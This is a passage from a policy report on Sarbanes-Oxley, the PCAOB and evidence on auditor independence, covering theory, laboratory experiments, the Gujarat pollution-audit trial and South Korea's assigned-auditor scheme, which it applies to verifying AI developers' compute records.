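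In the 1970s a congressional report recommended an independent regulator much like the PCAOB, but the profession fought it off, as a PCAOB board member recalled in the speech *In the Arena*. In June 2002 the Senate Banking Committee approved a new bill by 17 votes to 4. It was still unclear whether Congress would act until a second company, WorldCom, collapsed in an accounting scandal, according to *Accounting's Big Lie*, a report by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. The *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* became law on 30 July.

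### The independence rules

*Public Company Accounting Reform and Investor Protection Act of 2002* (2002), the Senate Banking Committee's report on the bill under its original name, shows that the committee was most worried about audit firms' consulting work. In 1988 the largest firms earned 55% of their revenue from accounting and auditing and 22% from management consulting. By 1999 the shares were 31% and 50%. Then-recent SEC filings showed an average of $2.69 in other fees for every dollar of audit fees.

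The committee compared these figures with a rise in restatements, from an average of 49 a year in 1990–97 to 150 a year in 1999 and 2000. The comparison suggests a link, but the two could have risen for unrelated reasons. Enron also fits the pattern poorly, since it paid Andersen only about $1.08 for other work per dollar of audit fees, well below the average.

Congress barred audit firms from selling certain services to public companies they audit. Most of the bans are meant to keep auditors from checking their own work. The firm may not keep the client's books, design its financial information systems, value its assets, do its actuarial calculations or run its internal audit. It may not perform management functions or recruit the client's executives, because it would then be part of the management it is supposed to examine. It also may not act as the client's lawyer, expert witness, broker,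 investment adviser or investment banker, because those roles promote the client's interests.

The committee had a recent example of the first danger. At Superior Bank in Illinois, an accounting firm had supplied the method for valuing some risky assets as a consultant, then audited the resulting value. The value was too high, and the bank failed.

Several witnesses wanted to ban all consulting for audit clients. John Biggs, who ran the pension fund TIAA-CREF, pointed out that even when the audit committee hires the auditor, managers control nearly all the other work the firm could get from the company. The senators considered a total ban but settled for the list of banned services, which the PCAOB can extend. An audit firm may sell an audit client any service not on the list, including tax advice, if the audit committee approves it in advance. It may sell any service to companies it does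 not audit.

These rules would have barred Andersen from doing internal audit work for Enron. They are less clear about advice on how to account for a planned deal, and Andersen helped shape Fastow's partnerships by giving that kind of advice.

#### Investments, business ties and partners' pay

Regulation S-X, the SEC's rules for company accounts and their auditors, restricts an auditor's financial ties to its clients. The firm, the staff on the audit and their close relatives may not own the client's shares or, with a few exceptions such as ordinary home mortgages, borrow from it. The firm may not go into business with the client or its directors, though it may buy the client's products as an ordinary customer. It may not accept a fee that depends on the result of its work. If the same rules applied to compute records, an accounting firm that had a joint venture with an AI developer could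 not check that developer's figures.

In 2003 the SEC barred audit partners from earning money for selling their audit clients anything other than audit work. This rule would have prohibited at least part of Andersen's practice of tying Robert Allgyer's pay to how much Waste Management spent with the firm. Firms may still reward a partner for keeping a client's audit.

#### Rotation and the cooling-off year

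A partner who works with the same managers for years may come to trust them too much, or may not want to admit that they missed something earlier. Congress therefore limited the lead partner and the reviewing partner to five consecutive years on one client. Under the SEC's rules, they must then stay off that client's audit for five years, while other senior partners on the audit must leave for two years after serving seven. The old system already made partner rotation and a second partner's review conditions of membership, so Congress mostly tightened existing practice and gave it the force of law.

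The cooling-off rule deals with auditors who hope to work for the client. A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive, finance chief, controller or chief accounting officer worked on the company's audit for that firm within the year before the new audit began. Former Comptroller General Charles Bowsher, the last chairman of the Public Oversight Board, had asked for a two-year period, while the head of Deloitte opposed any period as too costly.

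The Act's one-year cooling-off period is short, and it covers only members of the audit team who take one of the top jobs at the company they audited. The former Andersen auditors who ran Waste Management's finances could each have taken the job after waiting a year.

#### The audit committee as employer

Some auditors had come to see the client's managers as the people they worked for. The Act makes the audit committee directly responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the auditor. Committee members must be directors who take no consulting fees from the company and have no other affiliation with it. The auditor must tell the committee which accounting policies matter most, what alternatives it discussed with managers and which it preferred. It must also pass on important written communications with managers, such as a list of errors the company has not corrected.

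This rule directly addresses Andersen's silence before Enron's audit committee in February 2001, though a partner determined to say little could still have described the partnerships only in general terms. It would have changed much less at Waste Management, where the audit committee already knew how large the errors were. A separate provision is more relevant to that case because it requires published accounts to include every material correction the auditor has identified. But the auditor still decides what is material, and Andersen's senior partners had persuaded themselves that Waste Management's errors were not material.

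In a similar case, Andersen proposed $51 million of corrections to Enron's 1997 accounts, which would have cut Enron's income for the year from $105 million to $54 million. Enron declined to make them, and Andersen approved the accounts, according to POGO.

### How the PCAOB works

The PCAOB's power starts with registration, because a firm cannot audit an American public company without it. Losing registration ends that part of a firm's business. In its application, a firm lists its public clients, what each paid for audit and other work, its accountants, and any proceedings against them. It must also agree to produce documents and testimony on request, and require its staff to agree to the same as a condition of employment. Foreign firms that audit companies listed in the United States must also register. Congress later extended the system to the auditors of brokers and dealers.

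The PCAOB writes the standards for auditing, quality control, ethics and independence, which the profession used to write itself. One standard requires an experienced reviewer from outside the audit team to approve each report before the firm issues it. That reviewer can block a report, a power that Andersen's Professional Standards Group did not have. Firms must also have a procedure for consulting specialists, but the Act does not require an audit team to follow their advice.

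*Inspections* replaced peer review for public-company audits. The PCAOB's own staff visit firms with more than 100 public clients every year and the rest at least once every three years. They choose which audits to examine, and Congress expressly allowed them to include audits in litigation. Peer review had excluded such audits, which kept Deloitte from examining Enron's. In 2024 PCAOB staff inspected 171 firms and examined parts of 803 public-company audits, according to the speech *In the Arena*.

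For *discipline*, the original Act let the PCAOB fine a firm up to $2 million and an individual up to $100,000 for each violation. The limits rose to $15 million and $750,000 for intentional, reckless or repeatedly negligent conduct. The PCAOB can also order training, restrict a firm's activities, bar individuals, revoke a registration, and punish a firm for failing to supervise its staff. These sanctions fill much of the gap between a small fine and closure that Andersen's case had exposed.

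Disciplinary cases are slow to become public, though. Hearings are closed unless the PCAOB has good cause to open them and the parties consent. An appeal to the SEC normally suspends the penalty, and the PCAOB announces the case only after the suspension ends.

#### Who appoints it and who pays

The SEC appoints the PCAOB's five members after consulting the Federal Reserve's chairman and the Treasury secretary. Exactly two members must be or have been certified public accountants. All five work full time and may take no money from accounting firms except fixed retirement payments. The SEC approves the PCAOB's rules and budget and can change its penalties. Congress let the SEC remove members only for good cause, but the Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2010.

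To prevent another refusal like that of May 2000, Congress put most of the cost on public companies. The PCAOB calculates each company's share from its stock-market value:

company's fee = amount to be raised × company's average market value ÷ total average market value of all companies that pay

Suppose, using invented figures, that the PCAOB needs $400 million and the companies that fund it are together worth $50 trillion. A company worth $100 billion, or 0.2% of the total, would pay $800,000, whichever auditor it chose and whatever the inspectors found. Audit firms pay only registration and annual fees that cover the cost of processing their paperwork, so they cannot stop an investigation by withholding money. Writing for the Cato Institute in 2026, a PCAOB board member complained that this funding arrangement gives the regulator an almost unlimited claim on more than 8,400 companies,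 with little restraint from the SEC.

A government could fund supervision of compute records similarly, by charging developers according to the number of chips they own. But Congress funded only the regulator this way, and auditors still negotiate their fees with the companies they audit.

### Rules on keeping records

The Act set the seven-year retention rule for working papers, and Regulation S-X extends it to letters, emails and other records that contain conclusions, opinions, analyses or financial data about the audit, including any that contradict the final opinion. A firm can still throw away routine drafts, but it must keep a memo in which a specialist objected to the accounting. Andersen's policy of keeping only essential papers put that kind of document at risk.

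The PCAOB also sets a deadline for closing the audit file. Firms originally had 45 days after the release of the audit report, and in 2024 the PCAOB adopted a limit of 14 days. After the deadline, nobody may delete anything from the file, and anyone who adds a document must record the date, their name and the reason. A custodian of compute records would need a similar rule, since a developer or one of its employees might otherwise alter the figures for a training run after a regulator had started asking about it.

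Congress backed these duties with two new crimes. Under one of them, 18 U.S.C. 1519, anyone who knowingly destroys, alters or falsifies a record to obstruct a federal investigation faces up to 20 years in prison. The law covers acts done "in relation to or contemplation of" a federal matter, so the investigation need not have begun. It also covers people who destroy records themselves, whereas the law used against Andersen covered only those who persuaded others to do so.

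Under 18 U.S.C. 1520, an auditor of a public company who knowingly and wilfully fails to keep the required papers can go to prison for up to ten years, and prosecutors don't have to prove that the auditor intended to obstruct anyone. Section 1520 would not cover the keeper of an AI developer's compute records unless Congress rewrote it, but Section 1519 already applies to anyone, provided that a federal agency has authority over the matter.

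Both laws work by deterrence. Neither restores a lost file, and nothing in the Act requires an audit firm to deposit a copy of its papers with anyone else.

### Rules on releasing information

During inspections, the PCAOB sees much confidential material about audit firms and their clients. Congress protected this material far better than the old system could. Litigants cannot obtain the PCAOB's inspection and investigation files, and the public cannot get them through a freedom-of-information request. The PCAOB may give the files to the SEC. When it judges this necessary to protect investors or carry out the Act, it may also give them to the US attorney general, certain financial regulators, state attorneys general in criminal cases and state accountancy boards, all of whom must keep them secret. In 2010 Congress added foreign audit regulators, on condition that they promise confidentiality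 and explain the controls and laws that would protect the files.

This is the most useful part of the Act to copy for compute records. It lists who may receive information and for what purposes, and it requires recipients to keep the information confidential. The foreign provision resembles the hardest case for a custodian, which is giving a developer's records to another government. But these rules cover only what the PCAOB holds, not an audit firm's own files, and legal privilege does not prevent theft.

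The PCAOB gives the SEC its detailed inspection findings and publishes a version of the report that does not name the companies whose audits the inspectors criticised. It leaves criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls out of the public version for at least 12 months. If the firm fixes the problems to the PCAOB's satisfaction in that time, the criticisms are never published.

The senators wanted to give firms a reason to improve quickly, and the threat of publication probably does. But while the criticisms stay private, investors rely on a firm without knowing the weaknesses the regulator has found. The wait can also last much longer than a year. Treasury & Risk's *PCAOB faults Deloitte on audits* (2011) reported that the PCAOB first published such criticisms of a Big Four firm in October 2011, from a 2007 inspection of Deloitte.

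#### The duty to report illegal acts

The Act left in place Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995. That rule comes closer to making auditors report on their clients, and it works in steps.

1. An auditor who comes across signs of an illegal act works out whether one probably occurred.
2. If so, the auditor tells the company's managers and makes sure that the audit committee knows, unless the matter is clearly trivial.
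3. The auditor then considers whether the act has a material effect on the accounts, whether the company has failed to deal with it properly, and whether that failure is likely to require a change to the audit opinion or the auditor's resignation. If the answer to all of these is yes, the auditor reports to the full board of directors.
4. The board has one business day to inform the SEC and send the auditor a copy of its notice.
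5. If no copy arrives, the auditor has one more business day to give its own report to the SEC. Resigning does not remove this duty.

The law protects auditors from private lawsuits over what they report, but such reports have been rare. A company can stop the process by taking action at the second or third step, which may be the best result for investors, but then the SEC gets no report. The auditor also has to conclude that something was probably illegal, whereas most disputes over accounts are about judgement. Andersen could have believed that Enron's "non-recurring" label was misleading and still told itself that the steps did not apply.

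A custodian would have the same problem when a developer's compute total is near a threshold, because the evidence may leave that total uncertain by a factor of two. If the custodian had to report only when it was confident of a breach, it would rarely have to report. A safer rule would require it to report any total it could not reconcile within a stated margin and let the regulator decide what the discrepancy meant.

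### Why companies still choose and pay their auditors

The senators wrote that there was "arguably an inherent conflict" in a company paying for its own audit, but they saw a "more substantial" conflict in auditors selling consulting to the companies they audited. So they limited consulting and moved the power to hire and fire the auditor from managers to the audit committee. They did not propose a public auditor or an outside body to assign audit firms to companies.

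Lawmakers came closer to limiting how long a firm could keep a client. Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, wanted them to consider making companies change audit firms every five to seven years so that "fresh and skeptical eyes" would look at the figures. The Public Oversight Board's parting plan also called for a change every seven years. Harold Williams, another former chairman, suggested a fixed term of five or seven years during which the company could not dismiss its auditor. His version addresses the threat of dismissal directly, whereas ordinary rotation mainly reduces how many years of fees a firm can lose.

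Roderick Hills, also a former SEC chairman, disagreed, telling the committee that a forced change "can only lower the quality of audits and increase their costs". Shaun O'Malley, who had run Price Waterhouse, also expected audits to suffer. A new firm has to learn the client's business and may miss things in its first years that the old one would have caught.

Congress required audit firms to rotate the partners on a company's audit and ordered a study of whether companies should also have to change audit firms periodically. The study, published in November 2003, concluded that mandatory firm rotation might not be the most efficient way to strengthen auditor independence, given the financial cost and the loss of the previous auditor's knowledge of the company. It also concluded that regulators needed several years' experience with the new rules before deciding whether to require it. American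 law still does not require firm rotation.

POGO argues that the Act left the basic problem untouched because it kept the client-pays model. It wants lawmakers to consider having a regulator, stock exchange or insurer assign auditors, among other options. It also quotes the accounting scholar J. Edward Ketz, who thinks that companies hire only former auditors who "played ball" and that a one-year cooling-off period is too short to prevent this.

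Having an audit committee hire the auditor is a real improvement on letting the finance chief choose who examines his own accounts. Committee members have less to hide, and shareholders can sue them. But they are directors of the company, they spend its money, and bad accounts embarrass them too. Inside the audit firm, a partner's career still depends on keeping clients. According to POGO, Grant Thornton, a firm just below the Big Four in size, told regulators in 2011 that no partner wants to be the one to lose an important client. Critics and defenders of the Act agree that this pressure exists but disagree about how often it changes an auditor's opinion.

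### The rules and the four tasks of a custodian

A dash marks a task on which the rule has little direct effect.

| Rule | Receive | Check | Keep | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on consulting, investments and business ties | – | Remove some reasons to favour the client, but leave the audit fee | – | – |
| Partner rotation and cooling-off year | – | Bring in new people from the same firm and delay some job moves | – | – |
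| Appointment by the audit committee | The committee gets the auditor's main concerns in writing | Takes hiring away from managers; the company still pays | – | Only inside the company |
| Registration | The PCAOB gets lists of clients, fees and staff | Lets the PCAOB exclude a firm | – | Applications are partly public |
| Inspections | Firms must hand over their papers | The PCAOB re-examines a sample of audits | Test whether the files are complete | The SEC gets the findings; the public gets a limited version |
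| Discipline | Punishes refusal to produce documents | Punishes poor audits and poor supervision | Punishes poor record-keeping | Public only at the end |
| Fee on public companies | – | Frees the regulator, but not the auditor, from those it checks | – | – |
| Seven-year retention and closed files | – | Lets others retrace the auditor's work | Stops deletion and dates every addition | – |
| Sections 1519 and 1520 | – | – | Punish destruction, but require no second copy | – |
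| Confidentiality of PCAOB files | Encourages firms to cooperate | – | Protects against lawsuits, not theft | Names the recipients and binds them to secrecy |
| 12-month delay | – | Rewards firms that fix weaknesses | – | Keeps criticisms from the public, not the SEC |
| Section 10A | – | The auditor must follow up signs of illegal acts | – | Sends serious, uncorrected cases to the SEC |

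## Theory and experiments on auditors paid by those they check

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act left companies paying their own auditors, so it depends on auditors fearing exposure more than losing a client. Two decades earlier, economists had described the choice between risking exposure and risking the loss of a client, and psychologists later argued that auditors often don't notice they are making it. Researchers have since tested these ideas in laboratories, at factories in India, and in South Korea, where a regulator chooses the auditors of many companies.

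### What a client is worth to its auditor

*Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) gives the standard economic account. A new auditor has to spend time learning the client's business, and the client also spends time and money when it changes auditors. After the first audit, the existing auditor can therefore charge somewhat more than the work costs without losing the job. This extra profit, which economists call a quasi-rent, lasts only as long as the client stays.

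Suppose the client's managers threaten to leave unless the auditor accepts a misleading figure. An auditor who cares only about money will give in if

V > p × L

where V is the present value of the future profit from the client, p is the chance that somebody discovers the concession, and L is what the auditor would then lose in other clients, fines and damages.

Suppose an invented client brings its auditor $5 million of profit a year for ten years. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that profit is worth about $31 million today. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the loss L must exceed about $307 million to deter the auditor. If the chance is 50%, about $61 million is enough. These figures assume that a refusal always loses the client. If managers would carry out their threat only one time in three, the auditor's expected loss of profit from refusing is a third as large, and an L of about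 $102 million would be enough even with a 10% chance of discovery.

DeAngelo concluded that large audit firms should be more independent than small ones, because their profits from other clients work like a deposit that they forfeit if they are caught lying. If all clients are equally valuable and an auditor who lies to keep one has a 10% chance of being caught, honesty is more profitable only when the auditor expects to lose more than ten others as a result. A firm with six clients doesn't have that many to lose, while a firm with 2,000 would need to fear losing only about one in 200.

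But the theory treats an audit firm as a single decision-maker. At Andersen, Enron mattered far more to the Houston office than to the firm as a whole, while the scandal mostly hurt colleagues in other offices.

Only a few companies train the largest models, so the theory also suggests that a custodian of compute records that worked for them alone would have too few clients for the risk of losing the others to be a strong deterrent. A Big Four firm has thousands of other clients, but they would leave only if they thought a failure over compute records cast doubt on its ordinary audits.

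### Reputation and gatekeepers

Defenders of the client-pays model expect L to be large because an auditor's main product is credibility. Companies with trusted accounts can raise money more cheaply, so honest companies should avoid an auditor known for approving any accounts. The auditor also gains much less from a fraud than the client does, since it receives only a fee.

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, applied this argument to *gatekeepers*, his term for auditors, securities lawyers, credit-rating agencies and others who lend their reputations to companies raising money. After Enron, he argued that the balance had shifted in the 1990s because court rulings and new laws had made it harder for investors to sue auditors, while the growth of consulting had made each client more valuable. Consulting also gave managers a quiet way to punish a difficult auditor, since investors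 notice when a company dismisses its auditor but are unlikely to notice when it buys less consulting from it.

Reputation helps only if clients want a strict auditor. A company that needs investors' money has some reason to want one. An AI developer that buys a compute audit only to satisfy a regulator has less reason, and might prefer an auditor known for leniency. The developer's insurers or large customers could give it more reason to want a strict auditor if they began to rely on the results.

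### Bias that auditors do not notice

Both arguments assume that auditors know when they are giving in. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) instead propose a theory of "moral seduction", in which professionals are often unaware that conflicts of interest have compromised them.

Psychologists who take this view argue that self-interest influences people quickly and automatically, whereas acting on professional duty takes conscious effort. An auditor who hopes to keep a client may, without ever deciding to be dishonest, find its explanations a little more convincing and stop asking questions a little sooner. Accepting one borderline estimate then makes the next one easier to accept.

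If this is right, heavier penalties will do less than DeAngelo's inequality implies. A partner who sincerely believes a figure is acceptable thinks there is nothing to discover, so he has no reason to weigh p and L. Penalties would still deter deliberate fraud and might persuade a firm to have more people review its work, but unconscious bias would remain as long as the auditor had a reason to favour the client.

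Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether people believe their own slanted judgements. They assigned participants to value a company for one side and compared the participants' public valuations with their private judgements, which participants had a clear incentive to make objective. The private judgements leaned the same way, which suggests that participants believed them and were not knowingly shading their public figures to help their side.

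The experiment is striking because participants had only a weak tie to the side they worked for, and nobody's career depended on pleasing it. But a valuation exercise lacks much of what might restrain a real auditor, including a reviewing partner and the risk of a lawsuit. The experiment makes unconscious bias in auditing plausible but doesn't show how large it is.

### Changing who hires the auditor in the laboratory

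Mayhew and Pike (2004), in *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, ran experiments that varied who could hire and fire the auditor. When investors rather than managers had this power, auditors violated their independence less often. The researchers could count violations directly, which is almost impossible in real audits because outsiders rarely know what the auditor privately thought of the accounts.

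*Does regulator designation of auditors improve independence?* reports a similar result from an experiment with working auditors in eastern China. The researchers sent out 110 surveys and got 81 back. They varied whether a regulator had appointed the auditor and how high the risk of a lawsuit was. The auditors showed more independence when the regulator made the appointment. But auditors lose nothing by being independent in a survey, and they may give the answer they know to be correct.

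These studies support the suspicion that control over hiring matters. They don't show whether the effect would persist in a real market, where clients and auditors have money at stake and time to find ways around the rules.

### The trial at factories in Gujarat

The best evidence from a real market comes from pollution control. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 Gujarat had required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Private auditors visited the plants in the trial in three seasons of the year, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the state pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

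The system had strong safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. No audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, a stricter rule than Congress adopted for American companies. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, but it thought the reports so unreliable that it barely reviewed them. Plants that disclosed their audit fees paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480), while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors probably didn't take all the readings they reported.

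#### The new system

The trial covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
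- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also took unannounced measurements at a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors there did not know that anyone might check them.

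#### False readings

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particles, a common air pollutant, but the colleges found 59% of plants over it. Of the auditors' figures, 73% fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with only 19% of the colleges' readings. If plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, the colleges' readings should have clustered there too. Auditors seem to have chosen figures that would pass without attracting attention.

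The new system removed most of the false reporting, though not all of it.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just under the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | about 0.09 |

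A standard deviation is a measure of how widely readings vary, which lets the researchers combine different pollutants in one average.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more violations at plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them than at plants that had hired them, so the new system did not simply attract more honest auditors.

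The trial shows that better incentives can reduce deliberate false reporting. Auditors who invent readings know that they have not taken them, so the trial provides less evidence about sincere misjudgements of doubtful figures, which are what the theory of moral seduction addresses. The new system also cut the financial tie between auditor and plant, as the psychologists' theory recommends. The result is therefore only limited evidence against the view that incentives cannot correct bias.

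#### Emissions

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups and found that it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants under the old system accounted for part of the difference, which shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings.

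The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions and many remained over the limit. Duflo and colleagues explain this by how the regulator punished violations, since plants responded to accurate audits where they expected them to lead to penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was up to 1.5 times over a limit, but in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit.

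#### Which part of the system worked

The trial cannot show which of the four parts mattered most, because every plant in the new system received all four. One clue is that reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began, though this before-and-after comparison was not randomised. Another is that auditors whose work the colleges had recently checked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, presumably because they realised that someone might check them there too.

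Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, a well-paid auditor could keep the extra money and invent the readings. If plants still chose their auditors, lenient ones would still attract business despite the checks. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring.

In DeAngelo's terms, assignment and fixed pay removed most of V, the value of pleasing the client, while repeat measurements raised p. If each reading has an independent 20% chance of being repeated, an auditor who falsifies ten readings has an 89% chance that checkers will repeat at least one of them. Because pollution varies from day to day, a single mismatch is weak evidence of falsification, but a pattern of low readings is hard to attribute to that variation.

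The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and had benefits of $7,300. They also warn that two years may be too short to show how people would adapt. With more time, auditors might have started to bribe the engineering colleges. About 30% of plants filed no audit report in a given year, and the new system did not clearly change that. A custodian of compute records would have a similar gap if a developer denied that the rules applied to it.

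### Assigned auditors in South Korea

South Korea has tested part of this idea on company accounts. Until the early 1980s, its accountants' institute assigned every company an auditor, and critics complained that auditors had no reason to improve. The government then let companies choose their own auditors, and critics blamed competition between auditors for poor work. In 1991 the regulator began assigning auditors to companies it considered risky, such as those with heavy debts or managers who owned the business. It ranked audit firms mainly by size and companies by assets, then paired them from the top of each list.

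Researchers can't redo a company's accounts the way they can retake a pollution reading, so they measure audit quality indirectly. Reported profit includes accruals, such as sales that customers have not yet paid for. Researchers estimate how large a company's accruals should be, given its industry and growth, and treat the unexplained part, called *discretionary accruals*, as a rough sign that managers have manipulated the profit.

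*Does auditor designation by the regulatory authority improve audit quality?* (Yi and Kim, 2009) found lower discretionary accruals at companies with assigned auditors, which suggests better audits. *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?* (Bae, Kallapur and Rho, 2013) reached the opposite conclusion after examining 8,618 annual accounts from 1993 to 2008, of which 1,024 had an assigned auditor. Assigned auditors charged more but worked fewer hours, and they were no more likely to issue a critical opinion. Their clients had larger discretionary accruals, counting both overstatements and understatements of profit.

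Bae and colleagues reproduced the earlier result only when they compared companies whose auditors were assigned with companies that always chose their own. The result disappeared when they added the years in which the first group chose its own auditors. The earlier result therefore probably reflected differences between the two groups of companies.

Their own comparison has weaknesses too. They argue that troubled companies put the most pressure on auditors, so assignment should have helped these companies most. But the regulator assigned auditors when a company was in difficulty, and financial trouble can distort accruals whoever the auditor is. The researchers adjusted for debt and losses, but this may not remove all of the distortion. Assignments also lasted less than two years on average, and just over half of the companies kept the assigned auditor once they could choose, so an auditor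 still had some reason to please the client. The results were similar, though, for assignments that lasted more than three years.

Investors seem to have trusted assigned auditors more. *Assigned Auditors and Market Valuation*, which covers 1994 to 2002, found that investors reacted more favourably to profits that an assigned auditor had checked. That trust is useful to a company, but it doesn't show that the audits were better, because investors could not see the quality of an audit any better than researchers could.

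#### Six years of choice, then three of assignment

In 2020 Korea began assigning auditors to many more companies. Listed companies now choose their auditor for six years, and then the regulator chooses for three. By 2021, 50.5% of listed companies had an auditor assigned under either this scheme or the older one for risky companies, according to Asia Economy's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit*, a report on a study by the Korean Accounting Association. Between 2019 and 2021, the average audit fee in the new scheme rose by 69%, to 230 million won, while audit hours rose by 29%.

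Discretionary accruals fell mainly in 2019, just before the assigned auditors arrived. Companies took this as proof that a change of auditor had helped and that assignment was unnecessary. But an auditor who expects another auditor to review last year's figures has good reason to correct any problems first. Companies also questioned the measure, arguing in Asia Economy's *Dimmed Accounting Reform* that accruals might have fallen because nervous auditors were allowing only the most conventional accounting treatments.

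More data have not settled the dispute. Two papers in the same 2025 issue of a Korean accounting journal report opposite average effects of auditor assignment on audit quality. *주기적 지정제도의 3년간 성과에 관한 연구* (2025), a study of the scheme's first three years, found that quality fell on average after assignment and rose only at companies whose previous auditor had served for six years or more. *주기적 감사인 지정기업과 자유수임 기업의 감사품질 및 지정기간 종료의 효과* (2025) found that quality rose during assignment and fell again once companies could choose their auditors. Even during assignment, quality was generally no better than at companies whose freely chosen auditors had served for the same length of time.

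*Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, by Kim and Kim, found an improvement, measured by how much companies smooth their profits from year to year. Mun found no significant effect in the early data. The government did not publish a list of the assigned companies, so Mun had to infer which they were, and mistakes in doing so could hide a real effect.

The regulator plans to reconsider the whole scheme from 2027, according to Edaily's *주기적 지정감사제 원점 재검토 앞두고…금융위, 저가 수임 감리 착수* (2026). The newspaper reports concern that audit firms may return to cut-price bids once assignments end, and the regulator has begun to examine low-priced audits.

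Korea's mixed results are compatible with those of the trial in Gujarat, because Korea changed less. The regulator picks the auditor, but the company still pays, and no second team routinely repeats the assigned auditor's work and adjusts the fee for accuracy. The regulator reviews a sample of listed companies' accounts, but it does so whether or not it assigned the auditor. A new auditor of a large company also has more to learn than someone taking a water sample. Korea's experience is a reason not to expect much from assignment alone.

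### Pollution readings and compute logs

Companies have the same reason to underreport compute as pollution, because a number slightly under a legal limit saves them trouble. A regulator could look for the pattern found in Gujarat's audit reports, which here would be many declared totals just below 10^26 FLOP and few just above. But a developer may legally plan a run to stay under the threshold, and there are so few runs of that size that a cluster could be chance. In Gujarat, too, the clustering was only grounds for suspicion until the colleges took their own measurements.

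Chip counts are the compute records most like pollution readings. A second inspector can visit a data centre ten days after the first, count a sample of chips and compare their serial numbers with the register. A developer could borrow or move chips to pass an inspection, just as a factory can run its filters only on the day of a scheduled visit. But moving thousands of chips between unannounced inspections would be slow and easy to notice.

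Repeating a measurement is much harder for a training run than for a factory. A factory keeps polluting, so a sample taken ten days later measures much the same thing, but anyone who checks a training run after it ends depends on records made at the time. If the developer has falsified its utilisation log, two honest checkers will read the same false number, and a bonus for agreement would reward them for being wrong. A useful second check needs evidence that the developer did not produce, such as the electricity company's meter data or a rerun of short segments of the training run, as Shavit proposed.

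Some compute figures also involve judgement, because somebody has to decide whether a job was a failed experiment or part of the final model's training, and which utilisation figure to accept when the evidence supports a range. This is closer to auditing a company's accounts, where the evidence from Korea is more relevant and unconscious bias is a greater danger. The auditors in Gujarat also knew which pipe and chimney to measure, and were not looking for a second factory that the owner had left off the register.

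The market for compute audits would be far smaller than Gujarat's, which had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, so an auditor there had little reason to please any one plant in the hope of future work. With five developers and three qualified firms, each firm could expect to audit every developer again, even under random assignment. The developers would also have far more money to offer than a small textile factory. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex fields, where an auditor needs time to learn the client's books, but longer assignments would also give the two sides more time to grow close.

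Repeat checks of compute logs also increase the risk of leaks, which was not a concern in Gujarat. A water sample reveals little that a competitor could use, whereas detailed compute logs may reveal how a developer trains its models, and each extra checker is another organisation that could leak them. A regulator could reduce the risk by having second teams repeat only chip counts and meter readings, but then only one checker would have verified the figures for utilisation and the purpose of each job.

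## What statistics from real audits show

No regulator has assigned auditors to American public companies at random, so researchers have to judge the quality of auditors' work indirectly, from public records. They count restatements, lawsuits and auditors' warnings, and measure how share prices react when companies announce their profits. A restatement means that somebody found an error, but a company that never restates may have had sound accounts, or bad ones that nobody examined closely.

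### Was Andersen worse than its rivals?

*Was Arthur Andersen Different?* (Eisenberg and Macey, 2004) compared restatements at about 1,000 large public companies from 1997 to 2001 and found no significant difference between Andersen's clients and those of the other large firms. This matters because, if Andersen was simply a bad firm, a government could protect itself by choosing a better one. The study counted substantive corrections of earnings, regardless of who found the error, and adjusted for the client's size, region and industry and for the year. Restatements became much more common over the period, but Andersen's share of them did not rise significantly.

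Eisenberg and Macey thought this called the prosecution of Andersen into question and supported Congress's decision to regulate every audit firm. They also saw little evidence that the largest firms competed on quality. This poses a difficulty for DeAngelo's theory, because an auditor can lose clients over its reputation only if clients can tell good auditors from bad ones.

The study is limited because restatements are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that Andersen had 200 clients in the sample and that 4% of companies normally restate. About eight of its clients would then restate. If its clients were 50% more likely to restate, about 12 would, and chance could easily explain the difference of four. Restatements also reveal only the errors that someone discovers. If Andersen's auditors had been unusually good at keeping problems hidden, its clients would have looked normal until someone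 else examined the books.

### How much fraud goes undetected

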